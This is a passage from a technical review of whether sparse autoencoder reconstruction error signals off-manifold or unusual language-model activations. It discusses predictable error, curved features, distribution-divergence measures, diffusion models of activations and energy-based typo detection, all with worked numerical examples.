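Here $a$ and $b$ are vectors, $B$ is a matrix and $c$ is a number, all chosen to minimize the squared prediction error. The measure of success was $R^2$, the fraction of the variance that the predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

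According to the paper's abstract, about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm can be predicted, but the detailed results vary more. The $R^2$ for the squared length was mostly between 0.70 and 0.95, with lower values in the first few and last few layers. The $R^2$ for the error vector ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, depending on the SAE. So one can often predict that an SAE will reconstruct a token badly without being able to predict the direction of the error.

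In Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the error's length from the token's identity, the number of active latents, the activation's length and the model's loss. These measurements did much worse than the full activation, except in the first few layers, where token identity was the best predictor. Dividing the error by the activation's length, which helped Zhou's image detector, would therefore not remove most of the differences between tokens.

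A small example shows why the error's length can be predictable. Suppose an SAE has no latents for two features, whose directions $y_1$ and $y_2$ are perpendicular and have length 1. When present, the first always has strength 3 and the second always has strength 2. If the SAE reconstructs everything else perfectly, the squared error is 9 when only the first is present, 4 when only the second is, and 13 when both are. The linear probe $a = 3y_1 + 2y_2$ gives these values. Real features vary in strength and overlap, so the prediction is only approximate.

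### Missing features and introduced error

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues assume that an activation is a sum of many features, only a few of which are present at a time, plus a dense part $D(x)$ that no small set of directions can represent. The dense part could be noise, for example. Suppose there are $n$ features and the SAE has learned the $m$ most common ones. Write $w_i$ and $y_i$ for a feature's true strength and direction, and $\hat{w}_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ for the SAE's versions. Then

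$$e(x) = \underbrace{\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} w_i y_i}_{\text{missing features}} + \underbrace{D(x)}_{\text{dense part}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\right)}_{\text{introduced error}}$$

Introduced error comes from the SAE reconstructing its learned features inaccurately. Suppose a text contains two learned features with strengths 5 and 3 and one feature missing from the SAE with strength 2, all in perpendicular directions. If the SAE returns strengths of 4 and 3, the squared error is 5, of which 4 comes from the missing feature and 1 is introduced.

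We can't observe these three sources directly in a real model. The regression instead splits the error into linear error, which $Bx + b$ predicts, and nonlinear error, which is the rest. A linear map can pick out a missing feature if its direction doesn't overlap much with the learned ones, but introduced error depends on which latents switch on, so it is harder to predict linearly. Engels and colleagues therefore think linear error is mostly missing features and the dense part, and nonlinear error is mostly introduced error.

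The correspondence isn't exact. If the SAE always returned four fifths of a feature's strength, a linear map could predict that introduced error perfectly. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the originals, so some shrinkage does occur. But it doesn't explain all of the linear error, because the predicted error would then point in the same direction as the activation, and their cosine similarity was only about 0.5.

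Engels and colleagues checked the interpretation on artificial activations made from an SAE's own reconstructions, so they knew every feature. They removed some of the dictionary to create missing features, and added noise either to the activation to imitate the dense part or to the reconstruction to imitate introduced error. Their estimate of the dense part correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activation, and their estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstruction. The method did not work on activations built from random directions, so its success may depend on the structure of the dictionary.

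Evidence from real errors is weaker. The researchers took one SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large and trained a new SAE on each error. The SAE trained on the linear error had an FVU of about 0.54, compared with about 0.59 for the one trained on the nonlinear error, and its latents were about five percentage points easier to interpret. Both differences are in the expected direction, since missing features should be easier for a new SAE to learn, but they are small. Both kinds of error also raised the model's loss, roughly in proportion to their size.

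### What a larger SAE would remove

Larger and smaller SAEs mostly have high error on the same tokens. Engels and colleagues took SAEs of different sizes for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents each, and predicted a larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error by a constant. The predictions were good, although they got worse as the difference in size increased. Using a larger SAE should therefore reduce the error on ordinary activations, but the tokens most likely to cause false alarms would stay largely the same.

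The linear error shrinks as SAEs grow, presumably because a larger SAE has learned more of the missing features. The nonlinear error, which is the variance left unexplained by the reconstruction and the linear prediction together, stayed roughly constant with SAE size in the middle layers of both Gemma models, provided the number of active latents stayed the same. In other layers it fell somewhat. Plots for individual tokens also showed linear error falling and nonlinear error mostly unchanged.

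Some linearly predictable error may also remain at any SAE size. When the researchers extended the trend for total FVU to very large SAEs, it levelled off above the nonlinear part. The dense part could explain this. The extrapolation assumes that the trends continue beyond the largest SAEs tested. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that predictable structure in the error is different from a floor fitted to a scaling curve. An SAE's error can be predictable because the SAE is too small, or because the error lies in a subspace that sparse codes represent badly at any size.

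Allowing more active latents reduces nonlinear error, but it also enlarges the set of outputs the decoder can produce, so the SAE may reconstruct edited states better too. A better encoder helps less. When Engels and colleagues kept the decoders fixed and searched for better codes with the same number of active latents, FVU fell by 3–5% and the nonlinear part barely changed. The amortisation gap, which is the error caused by the encoder's suboptimal codes, therefore seems to account for little of the error floor in these SAEs.

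In some comparisons, an SAE's size has little effect on its reconstruction error. Doubling the number of latents in Bhalla and colleagues' SAEs changed the variance explained by at most 1.3 percentage points, except in the standard SAEs with an $L_1$ penalty. For the TopK designs, the variance explained fell. The larger SAEs may have needed more training. Even so, a threshold chosen for one SAE may not suit another with a different size or sparsity.

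### Rare features and specialised text

An SAE with too few latents to represent every feature does best by learning the most common ones. Michaud and colleagues show this with a simple model in which each feature is either present or absent and needs one latent. A latent reduces the average loss in proportion to how often its feature occurs, so an SAE with $N$ latents should learn the $N$ most common features. If a feature occurs once in a million tokens, leaving it out adds almost nothing to the average loss, but the tokens that contain it will have larger errors.

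An SAE can also miss the features of a whole subject. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on layer 20 activations from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. On medical text, these SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs trained on general text. More of the Gemma Scope SAEs' error was linearly predictable, which suggests that it came from medical features they had not learned.

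A general SAE could therefore give an unedited sentence about a rare disease a higher error score than an edited sentence about the weather. The medical SAEs' training text had the same question-and-answer format as the test, so some of their improvement may come from learning the format rather than the medicine. This hardly matters for an error score, since an unfamiliar format can also cause a false alarm.

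Complex text can raise the error even when the SAE has learned every feature in it. A TopK SAE with $K = 50$ uses at most 50 latents per activation. If an activation contains 80 features, the weakest 30 become part of the error unless some latents represent combinations of features.

### Features that lie on curves

Features such as the day of the week lie on curves, not along the single directions assumed so far. An SAE may cover a curve with many separate directions, and points between those directions can have large errors even though they lie exactly on the manifold.

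Suppose the activations form a circle of radius 1, and a TopK SAE with $K = 1$ has $N$ evenly spaced decoder directions. The SAE reconstructs each activation as the nearest direction, scaled to minimize the error. If the activation is at an angle $\varphi$ from that direction, the error is $\sin\varphi$. The error is largest halfway between two directions, where it equals $\sin(180°/N)$. This is 0.71 with 4 latents, 0.38 with 8 and 0.13 with 24.

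These errors can rank activations in the wrong order. With 8 latents, a point on the circle halfway between two decoder directions is on the manifold but has an error of 0.38. A point halfway from the centre to the circle along a decoder direction is 0.5 from the manifold but has an error of zero. A second active latent could remove the error between directions, but it would also let the decoder reconstruct points throughout the circle's empty interior.

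In Michaud and colleagues' circle experiment, the loss fell gradually as the number of latents grew, and levelled off only once there were dozens. This loss includes the penalty on active latents, so some of the improvement may have come from sparser codes rather than smaller errors.

The loss fell much more slowly on higher-dimensional spheres. In six to eight dimensions, it fell roughly as $n^{-0.05}$ between 100 and 10,000 latents, so ten times as many latents reduced it by only about 11%. This slow decline could also cause the SAE to miss more of the rare features, if it keeps adding latents to a common curved feature instead. In one simulation with a single common curved feature, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

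But the result depends on the shape of the data. When the points also varied in length, between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. The SAEs had apparently learned a pair of opposite directions for each axis, which is enough to reconstruct any point in the subspace. Michaud and colleagues consider varying lengths more realistic, but they leave open whether curved features cause problems in real SAEs. They also found few near-duplicate decoder directions in Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, whereas an SAE that covered a curve very finely should have many.

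Bhalla and colleagues' SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B mixed capturing curves with tiling them. Individual latents reconstructed local stretches of a curve, so the SAE approximated the whole curve with roughly straight pieces. For example, on the curve for years, some latents were active for one year in every ten, and others carried information about the decade. To reconstruct a curve as well as they could, the SAEs needed many more latents than the number of dimensions the curve occupied. Bhalla and colleagues did not separately measure the error between neighbouring latents, so we don't know how much of the error on ordinary activations comes from curvature.

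Gaps between latent directions may not cause most of the differences in error length between tokens in real models. In the circle example with 8 latents, the errors on opposite sides of each direction largely cancel in a linear fit. The best linear map predicts only about 5% of the variance in the error vector, and a linear probe predicts none of the variation in its length. If such gaps caused most of the differences in real models, the length would probably be harder to predict than Engels and colleagues found. This is only suggestive, because a real activation contains other information that might reveal its position on a curve.

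### Can the predictable error be subtracted?

If most of the variation in the floor is predictable, it seems natural to subtract the prediction and use what is left as the score. For the squared length, this would be

$$s(x) = \|e(x)\|_2^2 - (a \cdot x + c)$$

With an $R^2$ of 0.9, the standard deviation of ordinary activations' scores falls to $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 32%, of its former value. If an edit raises the squared error by one old standard deviation without changing the prediction, it would then raise the score by about three new standard deviations.

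Most edits will change the prediction, because it depends on the activation. For example, the missing feature $y_1$ normally has a strength of 3. If we ignore the other missing feature, the probe is $a = 3y_1$ with $c = 0$. Adding $3y_1$ to an activation that lacks the feature raises both the squared error and the prediction by 9, so the corrected score stays at zero. This is reasonable, since the result looks like an ordinary activation that has the feature. Adding $30y_1$ raises the squared error by 900 but the prediction by only 90, so the corrected score rises to 810 and the edit can still be detected.

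Subtracting the predicted error vector is riskier. In the same example, the best linear map reproduces whatever amount of $y_1$ the activation contains. An edit that adds $30y_1$ pushes the feature to ten times its normal strength, but the error vector and the prediction are both $30y_1$, so the corrected score is zero, while the raw error is 30. The corrected score stays at zero however large the edit is. For features that the SAE has failed to learn, this correction removes true alarms as well as false ones.

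It would also leave the nonlinear error, which varies between tokens and changes little as SAEs grow. Engels and colleagues fitted and tested their regressions only on unedited activations, so a high $R^2$ there doesn't show that the predictions hold after an edit. Predicting the floor from the activation before the edit avoids these problems, but the regression is then unnecessary because whoever makes the edit can measure that activation's error directly.

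## Do reconstructions themselves fall outside the natural distribution?

By the triangle inequality, a small reconstruction error shows that an activation is near the manifold only if the reconstruction is also near the manifold. Researchers can't measure the reconstruction's distance from the manifold directly, but they can check whether a large set of reconstructions resembles a large set of real activations. Two groups have done this for Llama models and both found a difference, though this doesn't prove that the individual reconstructions are off-manifold.

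### Earth mover's distance

Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance, which is another name for the Wasserstein distance described earlier. For two sets of $N$ activations, it is

$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{\pi} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \|h_i - \hat{h}_{\pi(i)}\|_2$$

Here $\pi$ pairs the activations $h_i$ in the first set one-to-one with those in the second, and the minimum is over all such pairings. If the real activations are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and an autoencoder returns 1, 0, 3 and 2, every reconstruction has an error of 1, but the earth mover's distance is 0 because the two sets contain the same numbers.

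Grant and colleagues used a pretrained SAE for layer 25 of Llama 3 8B Instruct to reconstruct 2,000 activations. They used a fast approximation to measure the distance from these reconstructions to a separate sample of real activations. As a baseline, they measured the distance from the 2,000 originals to the same sample, because two finite samples never match exactly, even if they come from the same distribution.

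They made the same comparison for two other interventions. One adds the average difference between activations in two conditions to an activation. The other, distributed alignment search, learns new coordinates for the activation, some of which represent a chosen variable. It then swaps those coordinates between two inputs. For all three interventions, the distance was larger than the baseline.

The SAE result comes from one SAE, which the researchers used because it seemed to be the only one available for that model in their software library. They also caution that divergence doesn't make a method invalid.

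The earth mover's distance can also make bad reconstructions look good when there are few samples and many dimensions. Suppose activations have 4,096 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two random activations are about 90 apart, but each is only about 64 from the mean, so an autoencoder that always returned the mean would score better than a fresh sample of 2,000 real activations. Real activations vary mostly in far fewer directions, so the effect should be weaker for them. This effect can't explain why the SAE scored worse than the baseline, but it may have made the difference look smaller than it was.

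### Other measures of divergence

The paper's appendix repeats the comparison with seven more measures. Four use the distance or angle between individual activations, either to the nearest real activation or in the best one-to-one pairing. A fifth estimates the density at a given point by adding up small Gaussian bumps, one centered on each real activation.

The other two measures are themselves reconstruction errors, calculated from nearby real activations instead of a trained network. Local PCA fits a flat subspace to a small neighbourhood of real activations and measures how far a point lies from it. It works better than ordinary PCA on curved data. For example, if the data lie on a circle of radius 1, local PCA gives the correct distance of 1 for the centre, while ordinary PCA with two dimensions gives 0.

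Local PCA still fails beyond the edge of the data. In the earlier example, the data fill the segment from $(-1, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, and every neighbourhood lies on the horizontal axis, so local PCA gives the point $(5, 0)$ a distance of 0. The last measure rebuilds a point as a weighted sum of its neighbours, with weights that add up to 1 but can be negative. It can rebuild $(5, 0)$ as 41 times $(1, 0)$ minus 40 times $(0.9, 0)$. Only a small penalty on large weights discourages this.

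### Harmless and harmful divergence

Whether the divergence matters depends on the later layers. The null space of one weight matrix, described earlier, is the simplest case of harmless divergence. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to everything the network does after the edit. If $\psi$ is that whole computation and $X$ is a set of activations, the behavioural null space contains every change $v$ for which

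$$\psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in X$$

Suppose one coordinate is usually 1 in short sentences and 5 in long ones, and the later layers use only its sign. Setting it to 1 in the activation for a long sentence creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because 1 and 5 are both positive.

To illustrate harmful divergence, Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which an edit succeeds through a pathway that ordinary inputs leave unused. An activation has four numbers, which feed three ReLU units:

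$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5) \\
u_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5) \\
u_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}$$

The network sums the three units and predicts class A if the total is positive. Each class has two ordinary activations. The average for class A minus the average for class B is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. The edit adds this vector to the activations of class B to turn them into class A.

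| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, $(0, 1, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B activation, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B activation, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the prediction to class A, but the first does so only through $u_3$, which is zero for every ordinary activation. A researcher who saw only the prediction could wrongly conclude that the first edit had used the network's normal method of recognising class A.

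Grant and colleagues then move the edited activation to the nearest mixture of the two class A activations. The total falls to zero, which they take to confirm that the edit worked only because it was off-manifold. This check is less convincing than the table. The nearest mixture of the two class A activations is their average, and this network doesn't classify that average as class A. The correction also cancels the second edit, which used only the ordinary unit $u_1$.

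An edit can have an effect that appears only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network with a third class, C, the output also depends on a number supplied by the context. The first edited activation gives class A when that number is below 0.75 and class C when it is above. No unedited activation gives class C when the number is below 1. An experiment that used only values below 0.75 would miss the switch to class C.

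The researchers propose a practical test for harmless divergence. It fits a flat subspace to the real activations nearest the edited one, then adds the part of the edited activation that lies outside this subspace to many other real activations. If the output never changes by more than a small tolerance, the test classifies the divergence as harmless. They warn that the test is only an approximation and is especially likely to miss effects that occur only in certain contexts.

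These examples use networks with hand-chosen weights. The measurements on the Llama SAE show that its reconstructions diverge from real activations, but not whether the divergence is harmless or harmful.

A further experiment suggests that edits are more reliable when divergence is smaller. Grant and colleagues trained 30 versions of distributed alignment search on artificial data and tested each on classes it had not seen. Divergence during training, measured by earth mover's distance, explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new classes, although accuracy fell by only about 0.3 percentage points for each increase of 0.01 in the distance. Some of the training methods penalised divergence and others didn't, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between the methods. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a mild penalty on divergence reduced it without making the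 edits less successful, so at least some of the divergence was unnecessary.

### A diffusion model of activations

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, compared SAE reconstructions with the output of a diffusion model that they trained to imitate real activations. Diffusion models, which are used in many image generators, learn to turn random noise into realistic examples by gradually removing the noise. They trained versions of their model on one billion activations from the middle layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and another version on one billion activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

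Each training step starts with a real activation $z_0$, rescaled so that every coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It mixes in Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$:

$$z_t = (1 - t)\,z_0 + t\,\varepsilon$$

At $t = 0$ the mixture $z_t$ is the clean activation, and at $t = 1$ it is pure noise. The network receives $z_t$ and $t$, and is trained with squared error to predict the difference $u = \varepsilon - z_0$. Subtracting $t u$ from the mixture recovers the activation. For example, if one coordinate of the activation is 3, the noise is −1 and $t$ is 0.5, then the mixture is 1 and $u$ is −4, and subtracting half of −4 from 1 gives 3.

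As with a denoising autoencoder, the best prediction is an average over every activation that could have gone into the mixture. At high noise levels, this average can be unlike any real activation. The model therefore generates a sample by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, with a new prediction at each step. Samples generated in one step covered only part of the range of real activations. After about 20 steps, samples were hard to tell apart from real activations in a plot of the two main directions of variation.

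Unlike the denoising autoencoders described earlier, this network trains on every noise level from 0 to 1. Its largest version for the 1B model has 3.3 billion parameters, more than the language model itself, while the SAE used for comparison has 0.1 billion.

### Fréchet distance

To compare sets of activations, Luo and colleagues used the Fréchet distance. If the two sets have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, the usual formula is

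$$\mathrm{FD} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|_2^2 + \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

For two sets of single numbers, the Fréchet distance is the squared difference between their means plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. If one set has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the other has mean 1 and standard deviation 3, the distance is 2.

The researchers compared 50,000 real activations with SAE reconstructions and with samples from the diffusion model. They also measured the distance between two separate samples of real activations, as a floor for the other distances. The table shows their results for the largest diffusion model trained on each Llama model, with each distance also given as a multiple of the floor.

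| Model | Floor | SAE reconstructions | Diffusion samples | SAE, relative to floor | Diffusion, relative to floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.22 | 1.99 | 0.53 | 9.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama 8B | 2.60 | 6.91 | 5.93 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

The ratios are easier to compare between models. In *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) trained similar diffusion models on activations from protein models. They also divide by the floor, because the distance grows with the number of dimensions.

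The SAE reconstructions were clearly further from real activations than the floor in both Llama models. The diffusion samples were closer than the reconstructions, even though Luo and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the SAE, which starts from real activations while the diffusion model starts from noise. For the 1B model, even the smallest diffusion model produced closer samples, with a distance of 0.68. For the 8B model the difference was much smaller, with a distance of 5.93 for the diffusion samples and 6.91 for the SAE reconstructions. If 6.91 showed that the reconstructions were off-manifold, it would be hard to call the diffusion samples realistic.

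### Off-manifold or missing variance?

A set of reconstructions can have a high Fréchet distance from the data even when every reconstruction is on the manifold. Suppose the data are spread evenly along the segment from −1 to 1, and an autoencoder halves every number. All the reconstructions are still on the segment, but their standard deviation falls from 0.577 to 0.289, so the Fréchet distance is about 0.083. The earth mover's distance has the same problem, since it is 0.25 in this example.

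SAE reconstructions usually lose some variance, and the effect on the Fréchet distance depends on which directions lose it. Suppose activations vary in 100 independent directions with a variance of 1 in each, and an SAE has an FVU of 0.15. If the reconstructions keep 85% of the variance in every direction, the Fréchet distance is about 0.6. If they reproduce 85 directions perfectly and leave out the other 15, the distance is 15. The same FVU can therefore give distances that differ by a factor of about 25, even if the SAE adds nothing abnormal to the activations. We can't tell from the distances for the two Llama SAEs how much of each comes from missing variance.

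The Fréchet distance can also be low for reconstructions that are off-manifold, because it uses only means and covariances. For example, if the data form two equal clusters centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.25, a single Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.0625 has a Fréchet distance of zero from them. Yet more than a third of the Gaussian's points fall between −0.5 and 0.5, where only about 2% of the data lie.

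Plots of the activations are also inconclusive. In Luo and colleagues' plot of the two main directions of variation, the 8B model's SAE reconstructions looked much like real activations. Grant and colleagues found that reconstructions diverged from real activations in their plots, but they used a different SAE at a later layer. They also chose the two directions using real activations and reconstructions together, so a consistent difference between the two groups could have influenced which directions were plotted.

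### Replacing activations with their reconstructions

Luo and colleagues also replaced the 8B model's activations with reconstructions from the SAE or the diffusion model and measured how much the next-token loss rose. They made the diffusion model's "reconstructions" by mixing each activation with an equal proportion of noise ($t = 0.5$) and removing the noise in 20 steps. The loss rose by 0.198 with the SAE and by 0.051 with the diffusion model. On the instruction-tuned version of Llama 8B, which neither the SAE nor the diffusion model had been trained on, the increases were 0.222 and 0.086.

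They suggest that SAE reconstructions do more damage because trading accuracy for sparsity leaves them further off-manifold. The experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, which is that the diffusion model may have made smaller changes. Noise of standard deviation 1 hides little about a direction in which activations vary much more than that, so the noisy mixture may keep more information than a small number of active latents. Testing the hypothesis would require comparing changes of equal length, as in Gurnee's experiment on GPT-2 small.

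These tests used only one SAE for each Llama model. SAEs with more active latents would probably preserve more variance and raise the loss less, so the size of the difference may depend heavily on the chosen SAE.

### Denoising steered activations

The diffusion model can also partly undo the damage from an edit. Luo and colleagues steered the 8B model by adding a vector to its activations, then mixed the edited activations with noise and denoised them as before. More noise allows a larger correction but also removes more of the edit.

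In one experiment, the researchers steered a language model with 500 randomly chosen SAE decoder directions. Another language model graded the text for fluency and for how well it expressed the intended concept. At the same level of concept expression, the text was more fluent with denoising. Denoising therefore did more than weaken the edits, since weaker edits would also have expressed the concept less. It brought similar improvements when the researchers steered towards positive or negative sentiment and towards traits such as flattery.

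Denoising sometimes visibly improved the text. In one comparison at equal fluency scores, ordinary steering towards positive sentiment made the model repeat the phrase "was a very good student", while with denoising it began a story about a girl born with a disability. In tests on the 1B model, denoising helped most when the added vector was at least as long as an average activation.

These results support the idea that strong steering, including steering along SAE decoder directions, moves activations off-manifold. They are weaker evidence about ordinary reconstructions, which don't contain a large added vector.

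Hinjos and Urcelay's experiments on proteins show that denoising can help even when the edit doesn't change an activation's length. They steered a small protein model towards higher or lower hydrophobicity, the tendency to repel water, and rescaled each edited activation to its original length. At a moderate steering strength, the change in hydrophobicity from steering up exceeded the change from steering down by 0.97 with denoising, but by only 0.11 without it, which could be chance.

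Hinjos and Urcelay also used the diffusion model's loss to measure how unusual the activations were. The loss rose from 0.869 without steering to 1.743 with the strongest steering, and one round of denoising reduced it to 0.944. But this drop isn't independent evidence that the activations had become normal, because the same diffusion model had made the correction. When they passed the finished protein sequences back through the protein model, the activations from the corrected runs were no more typical than those from the uncorrected ones.

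Denoising also changed the proteins when there was no edit to correct. It raised hydrophobicity whether it started low or high, apparently because it moved activations towards kinds of protein that are typical under the diffusion model. Denoising can therefore make an activation look more normal while removing information about its particular input.

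## Does the error rise on unusual inputs?

Reconstruction error could serve as a warning if it reliably rises when a model receives unusual input, even if it doesn't equal distance from the manifold. The best evidence comes from Suresh and colleagues, who measured how SAEs respond to misspelled and unfamiliar text. But their main score adds a second term that depends on the active latents, and their results don't show how much of the score's rise comes from reconstruction error.

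### Typos in children's stories

Large language models train on much of the internet, so it is hard to find text that is unfamiliar to them. Suresh and colleagues therefore trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on 650 million tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. The model has 8 layers, 25 million parameters and 512-dimensional activations. GPT-4 rarely makes spelling mistakes, so the small model should have seen almost no typos.

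The model read its text one character at a time, because a typo can change how a word divides into longer tokens.

The researchers then trained an SAE on each layer, using the same stories. To make unusual inputs, they picked a certain percentage of the words in a story and put one typo in each. A typo swapped two neighbouring letters, replaced a letter with one near it on the keyboard, or changed the capitalisation.

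In layer 6, the number of different latents active somewhere in the text grew almost in proportion to the percentage of misspelled words. When every word had a typo, the number was nearly 30% higher than for the original stories.

This number counts the different latents used across a whole story, while L0 counts the active latents for one activation. Suppose a story has 100 activations with 50 active latents each. If the activations share many latents, the story might use 1,000 different ones. If typos make the activations less alike, it might use 1,300, even though L0 is still 50 for every activation. The 30% rise therefore doesn't prove that single activations became harder to describe.

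Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Typos in 5% of each question's words lowered its accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active latents in layer 19 grew with the typo rate. On a version of the test that excludes questions likely to be in the training data, typos in 75% of words lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3% and raised the number of active latents by about 10%.

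Suresh and colleagues call the extra latents spurious and suggest that they distract the model. But their results are averages, so they don't show that the model failed on the questions with the most extra latents. Some of the extra latents may also represent misspelling, since the SAE for Llama was trained on real conversations with chatbots, which contain many typos.

### The energy score

Suresh and colleagues combined reconstruction error with the activity of the latents in what they call an energy score:

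$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - Dz\|_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log \frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error divided by $s$, the median error on the training data. In the second, $z_i$ is the strength of latent $i$ and $p_i$ is the fraction of training examples on which it is active. A latent active on 10% of examples has a weight of about 2.2, and one active on 0.1% has a weight of about 6.9. The weight is zero at 50% and negative above that, so very common latents lower the score.

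Suppose an ordinary activation has the median error and one active latent, with strength 3 and $p = 0.1$. Its energy is about 1 + 6.6, or 7.6. Now suppose a typo raises the error by half and activates a second latent, with strength 1 and $p = 0.001$. The energy becomes about 1.5 + 6.6 + 6.9, or 15.0. Reconstruction error accounts for only 0.5 of the 7.4 increase.

The table gives the mean energy of several kinds of text, measured at layer 6 of the small GPT-2 and layer 19 of Llama.

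| Model | Text | Mean energy | Change from clean stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 | Clean stories | 527.9 | |
| Small GPT-2 | Stories with typos in 50% of words | 568.7 | +7.7% |
| Small GPT-2 | Modern poetry | 558.0 | +5.7% |
| Small GPT-2 | Shakespeare | 600.4 | +13.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean stories | 771.8 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stories with typos in 80% of words | 858.9 | +11.3% |

This order makes sense because Shakespeare's English is further from a modern children's story than modern poetry is. Clean and misspelled stories overlapped more in Llama than in the small GPT-2, presumably because Llama's training data contained many typos.

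The energy scores were also almost the same when Suresh and colleagues repeated the experiment with three new random starting points, even though SAEs trained on the same data from different starting points learn different latents.

### How much of the score is reconstruction error?

Suresh and colleagues report that reconstruction error rose on typos, Shakespeare and poetry, but they don't say by how much. All their numerical comparisons with other detectors use the combined score.

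The formula suggests that reconstruction error might contribute little to the energy. Since $s$ is the median error, the first term should be about 1 for a typical training activation, so nearly all of the 527.9 for clean stories would come from the latents. Typos in half the words raised the energy by 40.8, and even if they doubled the reconstruction error, that would account for only about 1 of the increase.

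However, Suresh and colleagues say that their scaling makes the two terms similar in size, so they may have calculated the terms differently. For example, if the numerator sums the squared errors of all 512 coordinates but $s$ is a per-coordinate average, the first term would be about 512 and would make up most of the score. The same calculation for Llama would give about 4,096, far more than its whole score of 771.8, so this explanation doesn't easily fit both models. Reporting the two terms separately would settle the question.

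The energy score also depends on the activation's length. If an activation shrinks, its latents usually weaken and its error usually gets smaller, so both terms tend to fall. Reconstruction error failed on unfamiliar images in Zhou's experiments because their activations were short, and the energy score doesn't correct for length either.

Suresh and colleagues used only SAEs trained with an $L_1$ penalty, because these can activate as many latents as an input requires. A TopK SAE always activates the same number of latents, so that number can't rise on unusual text. The second term could still rise if rare latents replaced common ones. Reconstruction error might also be a better signal in a TopK SAE, which can't reduce the error by activating more latents, but these experiments don't test that.

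### Mild and extreme shifts

Suresh and colleagues turned the score into a detector by flagging any text whose energy was more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the mean for clean text. With typos in 80% of words, a threshold of two standard deviations correctly classified 97.7% of clean texts and 99.8% of misspelled ones, or 98.8% overall. A threshold of one standard deviation wrongly flagged about 15% of clean texts, and a threshold of three missed about 11% of misspelled ones.

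This test is very easy, because a spelling checker could also detect texts with typos in 80% of their words. The energy score's AUC was 0.999 on those texts, but 0.815 when only 20% of words had typos. If the scores of clean and misspelled texts were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.815 would mean that the threshold of two standard deviations caught only about 23% of the misspelled texts.

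The energy score still did better than the alternatives in the paper. At 20% typos, the AUC was 0.762 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.573 for entropy, which measures how uncertain the model's predictions are. At 80%, the AUCs were 0.982 and 0.784.

The correlation between energy and Mahalanobis distance was −0.07 at 20% typos and 0.66 at 80%. Suresh and colleagues take the weak correlation at 20% as a sign that their score captures something new. But if both scores measured distance from ordinary activations well, they would rank the same texts as furthest away, so at least one must be a poor measure of distance for mild shifts. The AUCs don't show which one, because they only measure how well a score separates texts with typos from texts without them.

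The higher correlation at 80% may reflect the difference between clean and misspelled texts rather than agreement about individual texts. The calculation seems to include both groups, and any two scores that are low for one group and high for the other will be correlated. With normal distributions and groups of equal size, two scores with AUCs of 0.999 and 0.982 would have a correlation of about 0.75 even if they were unrelated within each group.

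Energy scores from different layers mostly agreed about which texts had typos, which is unsurprising for the same reason. That comparison also used 80% typos, and since the detectors are nearly always right at that level, they must also agree on nearly every text.

A training experiment gives better evidence that the energy score distinguishes between individual texts. Suresh and colleagues sorted texts with the same typo rate into ten groups by energy, trained a separate copy of GPT-2 small on each group, and tested the copies on other misspelled text. At layer 6, training on texts above the 70th percentile of energy lowered the final loss by about 3% more than training on the lowest group. The difference between the best and lowest groups was about 1.9% when they sorted by Mahalanobis distance and only 0.3% when they sorted by entropy. High-energy texts therefore seem to contain more that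 the model has yet to learn, although the benefit of training on them was minimal in Llama.

A detector that used only the number of extra active latents in Llama distinguished successful adversarial prompts from failed ones with 67.8% accuracy. All of these results come from unusual texts rather than edited activations.

### Detecting unusual images from the code

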